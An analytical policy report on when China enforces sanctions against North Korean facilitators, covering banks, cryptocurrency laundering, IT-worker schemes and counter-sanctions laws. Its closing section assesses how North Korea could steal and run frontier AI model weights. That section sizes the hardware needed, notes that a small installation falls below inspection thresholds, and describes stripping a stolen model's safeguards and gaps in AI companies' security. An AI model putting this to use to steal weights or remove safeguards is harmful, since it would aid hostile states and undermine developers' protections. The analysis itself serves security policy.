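In July 2017 the US Treasury's FinCEN declared the Bank of Dandong a "primary money laundering concern", the same label it had given Banco Delta Asia in 2005. On 2 November FinCEN ordered American banks to close any correspondent accounts they held for the Bank of Dandong and to take steps to stop it from reaching them through another foreign bank's account.

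FinCEN had concluded that the Bank of Dandong gave North Korea access to the dollar system and had handled millions of dollars for companies involved in the North's weapons programmes. This was an administrative finding, not a court verdict. The conclusion is at least plausible, since the bank was a natural choice for border traders and Dandong Hongxiang had been a customer and shareholder.

FinCEN also reported in its advisory that sanctioned North Koreans and their front companies kept most of their accounts at major Chinese banks. But only the Bank of Dandong lost access to dollars, probably as much for its small size as for the evidence. This gave Beijing reason to complain that Washington's own enforcement was selective.

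After a similar American measure against a bank in Macau, the authorities there took over the bank and froze North Korean accounts. FinCEN mentions no such step in Dandong. The order made a takeover less necessary from the American point of view, because it cut the Dandong bank off from dollars whether or not China agreed.

Large Chinese banks stopped dealing openly with North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank in 2013. US prosecutors allege that the bank then worked through secret branches in China, Russia, Thailand, Libya, Austria and Kuwait. On 28 May 2020 they unsealed an indictment of 28 North Koreans and five Chinese. According to JD Supra's *Indictment Again Highlights the Role of Correspondent Banking in Money Laundering*, prosecutors accused the group of moving $2.5 billion through more than 250 front companies.

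The group used much the same method as Dandong Hongxiang on a larger scale, falsifying invoices and shipping destinations to hide the North Korean buyer. If a bank discovered the connection, the group opened a new company and continued. According to an earlier suit, one alleged front, Mingzheng International Trading, made 20 transfers in dollars worth about $1.9 million in October and November 2015.

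The United States did not have the defendants in custody when it published the indictment, and no Chinese proceedings against the five Chinese defendants are known. Beijing's usual objection to unilateral sanctions would carry less weight for the part of this case after August 2017, when the UN put the Foreign Trade Bank on its sanctions list and China became obliged to freeze the bank's assets.

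Chinese banks hold some of the missing evidence. In August 2019 a US appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day on three of them for refusing to hand over a Hong Kong company's records. Prosecutors suspected the company of handling hundreds of millions of dollars for a North Korean state body. A year of these fines would total about $18 million, which a large bank can afford.

### Stolen cryptocurrency and computers

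In March 2020 American prosecutors charged two Chinese citizens, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, with laundering more than $100 million in cryptocurrency between December 2017 and April 2019. Most of it was stolen from online exchanges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Laundering Over $100 Million in Cryptocurrency*. In one 2018 theft, North Korean hackers took nearly $250 million. They passed the money through hundreds of automated transfers and used doctored photographs to get past identity checks at the exchanges. Tian and Li allegedly passed money on for a fee.

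Prosecutors listed 113 cryptocurrency accounts and addresses. Many cryptocurrency transfers appear on public ledgers, so the Chinese police could have checked part of this evidence themselves. But the ledgers do not show who controlled an address, so investigators also need records from exchanges and banks. The charges remain allegations. The Justice Department thanked the South Korean police for their help but did not mention any help from China.

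The case of Sim Hyon Sop is unusual because China's answer is public. The UN Panel of Experts (2023) was investigating information that Sim, a KKBC representative, had recently moved to Dandong. A member state accused him of receiving $24 million in laundered cryptocurrency between 2021 and March 2023. It alleged that at least half the money had come from North Korean IT workers, some of whom had obtained jobs at American companies under false pretences.

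Sim allegedly used a Chinese currency trader, Wu Huihui, and a Hong Kong trader, Cheng Hung Man, to convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money and pay it to front companies, which could then buy goods for North Korea. The United States also accused Sim and his partners of dealings that earned North Korea nearly $700 million, and of buying it a helicopter in 2019.

China replied that it "did not find any illegal cyber financial activities" by these people within its borders. It added that Wu and Cheng's activities "do not fall into the scope prohibited by the Resolutions". The second argument has some basis, since the UN resolutions do not expressly ban the theft of cryptocurrency. But they require governments to freeze KKBC's money, in whatever form it is held.

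The passages that the Panel quoted also do not deny its most basic claims, that Sim was in Dandong and that he worked for KKBC. Resolution 2321 of 2016 requires a government to expel anyone it determines is working for a North Korean bank, whether or not the person has handled cryptocurrency. Because each government makes that determination itself, China could avoid the duty by never making it.

In January 2025 OFAC sanctioned Liaoning China Trade Industry, a company founded in Dandong in June 2019. OFAC linked it to Department 53, a body under North Korea's defence ministry that runs IT workers abroad. The company had supplied the department with laptops, desktop computers, graphics cards and network equipment, according to the Treasury statement that SecurityWeek quoted.

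Such goods are ordinary, but that would not be a defence if the company sent them to North Korea, because Resolution 2397 bans nearly all exports of machinery and electrical equipment to the country, a category that includes computers. The law is less clear if the goods went to IT workers in a third country instead. OFAC did not publish invoices or shipping records, so outsiders cannot tell where the equipment went or what the company knew about its customer.

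### American measures in 2026

The two main American actions of 2026 against North Korean IT workers named no Chinese facilitators. In March, OFAC sanctioned six people and two companies in North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. One of the six people, the head of a Vietnamese company, had allegedly converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans. On 28 October, OFAC sanctioned ten more people, all North Koreans or Russians, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*. The IT workers in that case were in North Korea and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026).

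Chinese companies had not necessarily left the business. As recently as August 2025, OFAC had listed a technology company in Shenyang for its part in an IT-worker scheme, according to The Korea Daily's *U.S. imposes sanctions on firms and individuals funding North Korea weapons*. Washington may have lacked new evidence or preferred not to start another dispute with Beijing over North Korea.

Washington had not stopped sanctioning Chinese companies in general. In June 2026 the Treasury listed nine people and companies from mainland China and Hong Kong for allegedly helping Iran buy military goods. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that China firmly opposed "illegal unilateral sanctions" that had no basis in international law and no authorisation from the Security Council. He added that China would take all necessary measures to protect its companies and citizens, according to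 Sputnik's *中國外交部回應美國借伊朗購買軍品制裁中國* (2026). In August he repeated the objection when Washington threatened countries that would not join its campaign against Iran, according to 崔's *China warns against unilateral sanctions after US vows 'economic asphyxiation' of Iran* (2026).

Lin was speaking about Iran, but the wording would fit most American measures against North Korea's Chinese facilitators. It lets the ministry reject a measure without discussing whether the company did what Washington alleges.

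### How well China's replies hold up

China has reason to be sceptical of some allegations. In the Sim case, the Panel attributed the main claims to an unnamed member state whose sources Beijing could not question. The Panel also referred readers to a public American indictment, but an indictment is an untested accusation. The C4ADS findings on Sun and Chi come from public records, and Thompson repeated the earlier C4ADS study's warning about missing financial data.

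Courts outside China have also found such evidence insufficient. Chinpo, a Singapore shipping agent, made a payment connected with a North Korean ship that was later caught carrying weapons from Cuba. A trial court convicted the firm under Singapore's regulations on UN sanctions, but the High Court overturned that conviction in May 2017 because prosecutors had not proved that the money could reasonably have helped the nuclear programme. The High Court upheld a second conviction, for sending money abroad without a licence, and agreed that Chinpo had moved more than $40 million to give North Korean entities access to the banking system.

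The Singapore courts heard the evidence in public and explained their decisions, but when China says that it found nothing illegal, it seldom explains where it looked. Its police can obtain bank records, question the people involved and visit their offices, none of which the UN Panel could do in China without permission. Because China has the best access, its findings of insufficient evidence would be persuasive if it gave some account of its investigations.

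China also had some influence over what the Panel published. Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat who coordinated the Panel from May 2021 to April 2023, later accused China and Russia of obstructing its investigations and diluting its reports, according to NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations*. He had lost the post in a dispute between those two countries and the Western powers, so he was not a neutral witness, but his complaint resembles what Hibbs reported about the launcher trucks a decade earlier.

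Beijing's objection to unilateral sanctions is a sound response to OFAC's list, but not to an allegation that someone in China is working for a bank on the UN list, such as KKBC.

Beijing may have acted without announcing it, for example by warning Chi, closing accounts at the Bank of Dandong or sending Sim home. Many North Korean workers have left China without a public explanation. MSMT estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 went home between 2023 and 2025, and describes their return as temporary. China may have ordered some of them out, or North Korea may have been replacing workers whom its closed border had kept abroad for years.

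## Which conditions best explain when Beijing acts?

No single condition separates the cases in which Beijing acted from those in which it did not. The investigation of Dandong Hongxiang probably began because American officials brought evidence to Beijing before publishing it. The UN had already listed KKBC by then. Broader measures, such as the 2017 halt to coal imports, carried out UN resolutions and needed no evidence against a particular company. These conclusions are tentative because few cases are known and several conditions were often present at once.

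### Six explanations

American officials credit their own evidence for China's action against Dandong Hongxiang, and one said that two visits to Beijing had forced it. Anthony Ruggiero, a former Treasury official, said in the Los Angeles Times' *To make North Korean sanctions stick, the ‘gloves are off’* that Beijing acted against the network "only after the United States issued sanctions". But Chinese police announced their investigation at least a week before OFAC listed the company, so he had the order wrong unless he meant the closure of its offices.

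Delivering the evidence privately may have mattered as much as the evidence itself. Once Washington has published its charges, a Chinese prosecution can look like obedience to American law. A private warning lets the Chinese police open a case first and present it as their own work, as the police in Liaoning did.

Beijing may also act because it fears its banks will lose access to the dollar, whatever it thinks of American law. Two days after the American charges, Daniel Fried of the State Department told the Senate that Chinese banks and companies should see dealing with North Korean firms as "risky; frankly not worth it", as Toh reported in *The U.S. Is Probing More Chinese Firms over North Korea Sanction Breaches* (2016). Sigal Mandelker, a Treasury under secretary, later made the threat more explicit, telling officials in Asia that Washington expected "100% implementation" of the sanctions.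 She also warned that it would target companies that should have known they were helping North Korea, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2018).

Other observers point to anger at North Korea's nuclear tests. VOA News' *Beijing Grumbles About US Sanctions on Chinese Firm* (2016) reported that the test of 9 September had angered China. Earlier that year, the Arms Control Association's *From Paper to Practice* predicted that Beijing would vary its enforcement with North Korea's behaviour and act only sporadically. It noted that the undefined "livelihood" exemption for coal left Beijing free to be strict or lenient. Events in 2006 fit this prediction well. China's large banks suspended dealings after the October test and relaxed the restrictions in mid-November, about two weeks after North Korea agreed to return to talks.

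Beijing's own explanation is legal. Its spokesmen say China enforces UN resolutions and rejects American sanctions, which implies that it should act when a case involves a UN listing. VOA News reported that Chinese authorities were investigating Dandong Hongxiang for its connection with KKBC, a bank on both the UN and American sanctions lists. That would be strong evidence for the legal explanation, but the article gives no source for the claim, and the Liaoning police never mentioned the bank.

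The company may also have been an easy target. A truck driver who had worked for Ma Xiaohong told the Los Angeles Times that she "had a special connection with the Chinese government". But by September 2016 she had lost her seat in the provincial congress over the Liaoning vote-buying scandal, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser suggested that she might have lost her political protection too.

The sixth explanation concerns Beijing's control over the border provinces. The Asan Forum's *China's Interests, Actors, and the Implementation of Sanctions against North Korea*, which predates the case, lists seven Chinese interests, including preventing a nuclear North Korea, preventing its collapse and appearing responsible. It argues that different officials pursue these interests at different stages. Diplomats in New York vote for sanctions, which makes China look responsible. Ministries in Beijing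 can then interpret the resolution leniently. For example, China published no list of banned luxury goods and did not treat a ski lift as a luxury, although Canada classed snowmobiles as luxuries. Local governments on the border then apply the rules while trying to protect trade.

The Asan Forum cites a 2012 study that found most firms in the border trade had fewer than 100 employees and revenues below $12 million. Beijing would find it hard to supervise so many small firms. But the article also reports that local government offices helped organise a trade fair in Dandong in October 2014, and that several companies named in UN Panel reports took part. This gives reason to doubt that control is so weak, since officials who can invite these companies can also warn them.

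### The cases side by side

The table compares nine cases in which Chinese authorities acted with nine in which they denied an allegation or took no visible action. "Nuclear test" means a test within three months of the action or allegation, and "bank threat" means Washington was pressing large Chinese banks at the time. "n/a" marks a condition that does not apply, usually because the measure covered a whole trade or many customers.

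| Case | US evidence | Bank threat | Nuclear test | UN ban | Lost protection | Border province | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical shipment, 2003 | Private, reportedly | No | No | No | Unknown | Yes | Cargo stopped |
| Banco Delta Asia, 2005 | Private, then public | Small bank only | No | No | No sign | No | Accounts frozen |
| State banks, 2006 | None known | Some | Yes | Partly | n/a | No | Dealings suspended |
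| Vanadium, 2009 | None known | No | Yes | Unclear | Unknown | Yes | Cargo seized |
| Foreign Trade Bank account, 2013 | Public | Some | Yes | Partly | n/a | No | Account closed |
| Dandong Hongxiang, 2016 | Private | Some | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Police investigation |
| Coal imports, February 2017 | n/a | Some | No | Yes | n/a | n/a | Imports halted |
| Bank customers, September 2017 | n/a | Yes | Yes | Partly | n/a | n/a | Limits, reportedly |
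| North Korean businesses, January 2018 | n/a | Yes | No | Yes | n/a | n/a | Businesses closed |
| Missile launchers, 2012 | UN Panel | No | No | Disputed | No | No | Denial |
| Chi Yupeng, 2017 | Public | Yes | Yes | Partly | No sign | Yes | None known |
| Sun Sidong, 2017 | Public | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No sign | Yes | None known |
| Bank of Dandong, 2017 | Public | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No sign | Yes | None known |
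| Foreign Trade Bank branches, 2020 | Public | Some | No | Yes | Unknown | Unclear | None known |
| Tian and Li, 2020 | Public | No | No | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Sim Hyon Sop, 2023 | Through UN Panel | No | No | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Denial |
| Procurement firms, 2024 | Public | No | No | Probably | Unknown | Not all | None known |
| Liaoning China Trade, 2025 | Public | No | No | Unclear | Unknown | Yes | None known |

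Five of the nine actions occurred close to a nuclear test, but so did three of the nine cases of inaction. Banks and customs officers, who can act and reverse course quickly, took most of the actions that followed tests. The coal halt of February 2017 came five months after a nuclear test, but only six days after a missile launch.

A clear UN ban applied in three of the cases where Beijing acted and in at least two where it did not. Those three actions all came after March 2016, when UN rules began to cover much more of North Korea's trade. Before then, Chinese authorities stopped cargoes and closed accounts without any clear UN duty to do so.

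Weak control of the border explains little of the difference between the two groups. The missile launchers came from a state-owned company that answered to the central government. In 2024 Washington sanctioned six people and five companies in China, accusing them of supplying North Korea's weapons programme. Walsh's *US sanctions grapple with China's murky North Korea networks* described workers entering one target's office in suburban Beijing after the announcement. Because that office was in the capital, the central government can hardly attribute the case to weak control over a distant province.

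American officials shared evidence privately in three cases, and the authorities acted in all three. But officials in Macau had done little about private American complaints until Washington moved publicly against Banco Delta Asia. Private evidence is therefore not always enough, and requests that Beijing ignored would usually leave no public record.

### Dandong Hongxiang, Chi Yupeng and Sun Sidong

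The most useful comparison is between Dandong Hongxiang in 2016 and the businesses of Chi Yupeng and Sun Sidong in 2017. Only Dandong Hongxiang is known to have faced a Chinese police investigation, although all three were private, traded heavily with North Korea and operated from Dandong, under the same provincial police. All three also faced American legal action within about 14 months of one another. In August 2017 the Justice Department sued for money belonging to Chi's company. In October The Wall Street Journal reported that the FBI was investigating Sun, and in November the Treasury sanctioned his network, according to the One Free Korea blog post *Treasury Dep’t hits Sun Sidong, N. Korea’s maritime smuggling & mineral exports* (2017).

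North Korea's nuclear test and the threat of sanctions on Chinese banks may explain the general rules Beijing issued in 2017, but they do not explain why the police investigated one trader and not the others. North Korea conducted its sixth and most powerful test on 3 September 2017, within weeks of the suit against Chi's company. The threat to Chinese banks was also stronger than in 2016, because of that month's executive order on secondary sanctions. Beijing responded that autumn with instructions to banks and an order to close joint ventures, rather than more prosecutions.

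Company size does not explain Beijing's decision either. Sun's company exported far less to North Korea than Dandong Hongxiang did, so it would have been the better choice if Beijing had wanted to punish a small company.

The legal difference is a more promising explanation. KKBC was on the UN list and the Workers' Party was not, and Sun's company had given up its ship well before Egypt found weapons on board. A Chinese prosecutor citing UN sanctions would have had a weaker case against either man than against Dandong Hongxiang. But the police could still have looked for ordinary economic crimes, the only kind they publicly accused Dandong Hongxiang of.

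A clear breach of UN rules was not enough on its own to make Beijing act. In 2017 OFAC sanctioned Dalian Global Unity Shipping, which the UN had already said was used to smuggle luxury goods in breach of its ban, according to the law firm Steptoe. No Chinese prosecution of the company has come to light.

Ma's political trouble probably helped investigators, but it is hard to say how much. Dandong also got a new party secretary in September 2016, which should have affected every trader in the city. Only the bribery scandal involved Ma personally. No similar scandal is known to have touched Chi or Sun, though either could have had patrons whom outsiders never identified.

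The remaining possible explanation is the evidence American officials shared privately with Beijing in 2016. No report mentions an American visit to Beijing about Chi or Sun before the public measures against them. This could be the decisive difference, but outsiders know about the 2016 visits only because an American official described them to a newspaper. American officials may have tried the same approach in 2017 without success. The novelty of the 2016 action may also have mattered, since Toh described it as the first of its kind against a Chinese firm. By the time Washington acted against Sun, Beijing had a standard reply about long-arm jurisdiction.

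### Testing the UN listing by dates

Dandong's city government publicised the company's renminbi programme with KKBC in July 2010, so local officials knew of the relationship for more than five years before the UN listed the bank on 2 March 2016. No Chinese action is known from that period. The Liaoning police announced their investigation about six and a half months after the listing. So far, the dates support Beijing's legal explanation.

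The months after March support it less well. China was obliged to freeze KKBC's assets at once, but the bank's Dandong office apparently stayed active until July. In June, the Commerce Ministry gave the Hongxiang group its oil licence.

A financial investigation can take months, so the delay alone may mean little. But Ma was reportedly detained in August or early September, closer to the American visits, one of which was in August, than to the listing. Most likely, the listing gave Beijing grounds for action that it could accept, and the Americans prompted it to act on them.

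The Sim case supports the same conclusion. By 2023 KKBC had been on the UN list for seven years, and the Panel gave China specific allegations about a man said to represent the bank in Dandong. China replied that it had found no illegal activity. This case had both a listing and specific evidence, although the evidence came through the UN and would have appeared in a public report whatever China did.

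### One company as a warning to the banks

Cheng Xiaohe of Renmin University, who thought China had to respond to concrete American allegations, also suggested why Beijing might stop at one case. He told The New York Times, in the article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, that Beijing could make an example of one fairly small company to warn banks and other large institutions of the risks of dealing with North Korea. Dandong Hongxiang was one of the largest traders on the border, but it was tiny compared with a state bank.

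Unlike the other explanations, his suggestion accounts for why Beijing did not prosecute Chi or Sun as well, since a warning needs only one example. It would also explain why the authorities were selective within the Hongxiang group. When Los Angeles Times reporters visited Dandong in 2017, the trading company's headquarters was closed, but the group's travel agency, a restaurant and a cargo firm were still operating. Washington had not charged those three businesses, and much of their work may have been legal at the time.

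But the police statement was an odd way to warn banks, because it mentioned neither banks nor North Korea. Bank managers could have worked out the reason from the American charges later that month, or heard it privately from their regulator. If they did, many took little notice, judging by what FinCEN reported in 2017 about North Korean accounts at major Chinese banks. A central bank circular from late 2016 naming Dandong Hongxiang would be good evidence for Cheng's theory, but none is public.

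Research on the later period also suggests that pressure on banks had limited reach. Wan Mahadi, Tan and Govindasamy studied why tougher American sanctions between 2017 and 2020 failed to end North Korea's nuclear programme. They blame gaps in enforcement, caused partly by selective compliance by China and other regional powers. They also blame North Korea's long economic isolation, which left it less vulnerable to outside pressure. Bank compliance checks do little to deter traders who use cash or barter.

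### Limits of the comparison

Eighteen cases are too few to decide between six explanations, particularly when several possible causes occur close together. In September 2017, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, the Security Council adopted new sanctions and Washington threatened foreign banks, all within three weeks. The reported instruction from China's central bank came in the same month, and any of the three events could have prompted it.

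The table also overstates the role of the United States. Most of the cases of inaction are in the table because an American prosecutor, the Treasury or an American research group made an accusation. Outsiders have looked closely at very few of the thousands of Chinese companies that have traded with North Korea, so Chinese courts could have jailed dozens of small smugglers in Dandong who do not appear in the table.

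Cases marked "none known" may likewise have involved quiet measures. Some of the other entries are judgements, especially those on the threat to banks and on political protection. In the main case, if the police detained Ma after the nuclear test of 9 September 2016, and not in August as JoongAng reported, the test again becomes a possible trigger.

The six explanations also leave out Beijing's relations with Kim Jong Un. Haggard and Zhang describe these as arm's-length in Kim's early years, and he did not visit China until March 2018. The last five actions in the table, from 2013 to January 2018, fall in that cool period. The North Korean restaurant in Shenyang reopened later in 2018, after three summits. Better relations may explain the inaction since January 2018 as well as any column in the table does, though North Korea has also conducted no known nuclear test since 2017.

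### China's counter-sanctions laws

In late 2026 KKBC is still on the UN list, so Beijing has the same legal reason to act as in 2016. But China has since passed laws that could penalise a bank for obeying OFAC.

The Commerce Ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021 that let it forbid people and companies in China to comply with a foreign law whose reach it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June. Its Article 12 prohibits carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations, according to JD Supra.

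The ministry did not use the blocking rules for five years. Its first order, on 2 May 2026, concerned five Chinese refineries that Washington had sanctioned over alleged trade with Iran, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). The order forbids Chinese people and companies from recognising or complying with those sanctions. It also binds foreigners in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies.

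The blocking rules do not apply to treaties and agreements that China has joined, and Mondaq gives the UN sanctions on North Korea as an example. A bank that freezes KKBC's money is therefore safe under these rules, but it could face difficulty if it freezes the money of a facilitator that is only on the American list.

Suppose OFAC lists a trading company in Dandong and the UN does not. Ten years ago the company's bank could have closed its account. If the ministry issued a blocking order for that company today, the bank would break Chinese law by closing the account because of the American listing. If it kept the account open, it would risk losing its dollar accounts in the United States. The bank could apply for an exemption, which is available to companies that show exceptional hardship (Fortune, 2026), or find a commercial reason to drop the customer. No blocking order is known to protect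 a company accused over its dealings with North Korea, so the problem is still hypothetical.

The bank threat remains because China's major state-owned lenders still need dollars. Fortune reports that the country's private refiners typically depend less on the American financial system than the large state refiners do, but that the biggest private ones have close links with those lenders. But payments in renminbi are harder for the American authorities to see, and a border trader can use them for most purchases inside China.

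Two regulations from April 2026 go further. Reed Smith explains that one took effect on 13 April and gives the Chinese government new tools against what it calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. The other limits information gathering on Chinese supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). This second rule could deter the kind of research that led C4ADS to the Hongxiang group, depending on how officials apply it, and so leave Washington with less evidence to bring to Beijing.

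### Relations with Washington

American officials would have no trouble getting a hearing in Beijing. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that at the earlier meetings the two governments extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and agreed to communicate better about AI risks.

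Getting a result would be harder, because Washington already wants China to buy more farm goods, ease its controls on rare-earth minerals and release two detained Americans. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step" and not all at once, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A case against a small border trader would be an easy concession, which gives Beijing a reason to agree to it but also to save it until it wants something.

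The truce also makes a US threat to cut a large Chinese bank off from the dollar less believable than it was in 2017. Doing so would probably end the truce, and China could respond by further restricting rare earth exports.

Beijing's public replies to American sanctions have become less accommodating. In 2016 its spokesman objected to long-arm jurisdiction but promised to punish violators. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commerce Ministry rejected American sanctions on Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets, which it called a "so-called issue". Global Times' *China urges US to correct wrongful practices over sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the next month the ministry condemned sanctions on two companies over alleged dealings with Cuba. The ministry did not offer to examine the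 companies' conduct in either reported statement. However, those sanctions rested on American policy alone, and Beijing might answer differently where a UN resolution applied.

### Relations with Pyongyang

Xi and Kim met in September 2025, and Xi visited Pyongyang in June 2026. Kim then made a one-day trip to Dandong in the autumn and arrived in Beijing for talks on 1 December. The Beijing trip was the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader since 1982, according to Seiler's *Kim Jong-un’s State Visit* (2026). Xi promised that China's "firm support" for Kim would not change. He also called for better cross-border infrastructure and an easier flow of people and goods, according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026).

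Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its account of the December talks. State media had also left them out in June, as Arab News' *Xi and Kim push for greater ties between China and North Korea* (2026) noted. China's November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, did not repeat Beijing's support for removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. In September 2016, by contrast, the Foreign Ministry had stressed China's great efforts towards that goal.

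CNA's *What Kim's state visit reveals about China's evolving priorities on North Korea* (2026) describes Beijing as playing down its differences with Kim, so Beijing's silence does not mean it has accepted a nuclear North Korea. A public trial of a major North Korean supplier would draw attention to those differences. Local officials in Dandong also have less reason to pursue traders when China's leader is asking for more trade.

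Beijing still seems to apply some UN limits. Choi Eun-ju of South Korea's Sejong Institute visited Chinese border towns in September 2026 and thought Kim would have been dissatisfied with the modest growth in trade since June, according to ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026). Lim Soo-ho, an analyst at a South Korean state think tank, said the restrictions on machinery and parts remained a major obstacle for the North's economy. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center in Washington called economic cooperation that UN resolutions restrict "the real test" of what China is willing to give. The modest trade growth could also mean that North Korea is short of money.

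Chinese pressure probably worries Kim less than it did in 2016, because North Korea has likely received economic and military aid from Russia in return for weapons and soldiers.

Another nuclear test might still anger Beijing, but it is less likely to lead to new rules. In May 2022, after a series of North Korean missile launches, China and Russia vetoed an American proposal for tougher UN sanctions.

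## What could China enforce if North Korea stole AI model weights?

China could do little to stop stolen model weights from spreading, because the file can be copied many times within hours. It could do more about the servers that run the model, and about people in China who rent out those servers, sell copies of the weights or handle the money. Much of that help would be a crime under Chinese law, regardless of Beijing's view of American sanctions. North Korea is not publicly known to have stolen a leading AI company's weights.

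### What a thief would have and need

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Leading companies rarely publish these figures, so suppose a model has one trillion parameters of two bytes each. The file is then two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive and takes about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second.

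Running the model is more demanding, because the weights have to fit into the fast memory of AI chips. The H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them. Servers usually hold eight such chips, so four servers would be enough, with some memory left for the model's working data. They would draw about 40 kilowatts, as much as 20 electric kettles. They could support a hacking unit, but not thousands of users or much further training.

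An inspector could easily miss an installation of that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whether inspectors should monitor only data centres above a certain size. The smallest threshold it mentions is equivalent to 1,000 H100s, about 30 times what this thief would need. The paper favours keeping a model's weights at a few heavily guarded sites, because inspectors can monitor a model's use only if they know about every running copy.

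North Korea would also need engineers, since a stolen file might come without the software its owner uses to run it. The engineers would probably want to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Having the weights makes this much easier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could then distribute the unrestricted version at scale.

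At least one North Korean group has some relevant experience. Genians, a South Korean security firm, found programs for running AI models locally on infrastructure it linked to the espionage group Kimsuky, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026). Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained its own model, and thought the group was still assembling and testing existing tools, according to The Hacker News' *Kimsuky Builds Offline AI Stack to Boost Phishing and Automate Malware Development* (2026). The programs, which included Ollama and GPT4All, can run small models on a single computer. Spreading a trillion-parameter model over four servers takes more skill, which plenty of engineers in China have.

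A stolen model would also lose its value quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading private models were less than a year ahead of the best ones anyone can download. Dandong Hongxiang had been using front companies for seven years when the Liaoning police announced their investigation. At that pace, the police would act long after downloadable models had caught up with the stolen one.

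### Evidence of North Korean attempts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none by North Korea has come to light since. This is only moderately reassuring, because a company might not notice a theft or might prefer not to announce it.

North Korean hackers account for almost half of all attacks on the technology industry, according to Collins (2026) in *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry*, but in most known cases they were after money. In 2026 Google found that a suspected North Korean group had tampered with victims' copies of Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, so that it downloaded malicious software. The victims were cryptocurrency organisations, not Anthropic, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged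 victims' Anthropic Claude Code*.

North Korea could also reach the weights through IT workers who use false identities. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to court records, hundreds of Fortune 500 companies have unknowingly hired North Koreans, and that FBI investigators found that some of these workers share information with hackers. An AI company or one of its contractors could make the same mistake. No such worker is publicly known to have reached a leading AI company's weights.

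Contractors are a security weakness. In April 2026, workers at outside data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including an unreleased one, for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a document the company published that August. Nothing in the account suggests a North Korean connection.

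Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that its security measures for weights were meant to stop non-state attackers. They include limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve certain actions. The data limits should help, because two terabytes is conspicuous as an outgoing transfer, even though it is small for a hard drive. In August 2026, the company still considered its safeguards unable to stop state hackers with previously unknown attack methods, and said no leading developer could stop them.

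In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled state hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, said both companies were well below the security they needed against China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a reasonable objection to the exact score, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point in August.

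North Korea has fewer hackers than China, but it has broken into well-defended companies. The FBI blamed it for taking more than $6 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026. Investigators believe the attackers first got into a software engineer's laptop (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). Attackers could target an AI company's engineers in the same way.

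In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. This produces a new and usually weaker model, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief the original. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that in September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distillation. Anthropic argued in its August report that stealing weights becomes more attractive as distillation gets harder.

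### Where Chinese facilitators could come in

Chinese help would be easiest to trace if North Korea wanted the servers inside the country. A server with eight AI chips weighs more than 100 kilograms and has serial numbers that the manufacturer can match to the first buyer. Someone has to buy it, declare it and put it on a truck or ship, which would leave much the same trail as Dandong Hongxiang's urea. A customs officer would not need a guarantee letter to know that the cargo was illegal, because Resolution 2397 bans computer exports to the North.

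Officers would still have to stop the shipment, and four servers would be easy to overlook among dozens of trucks. The same resolution has not kept Chinese cars out of Pyongyang. Strider, an American intelligence company, has linked 35 more Chinese companies to Liaoning China Trade Industry, the computer supplier that OFAC sanctioned in 2025.

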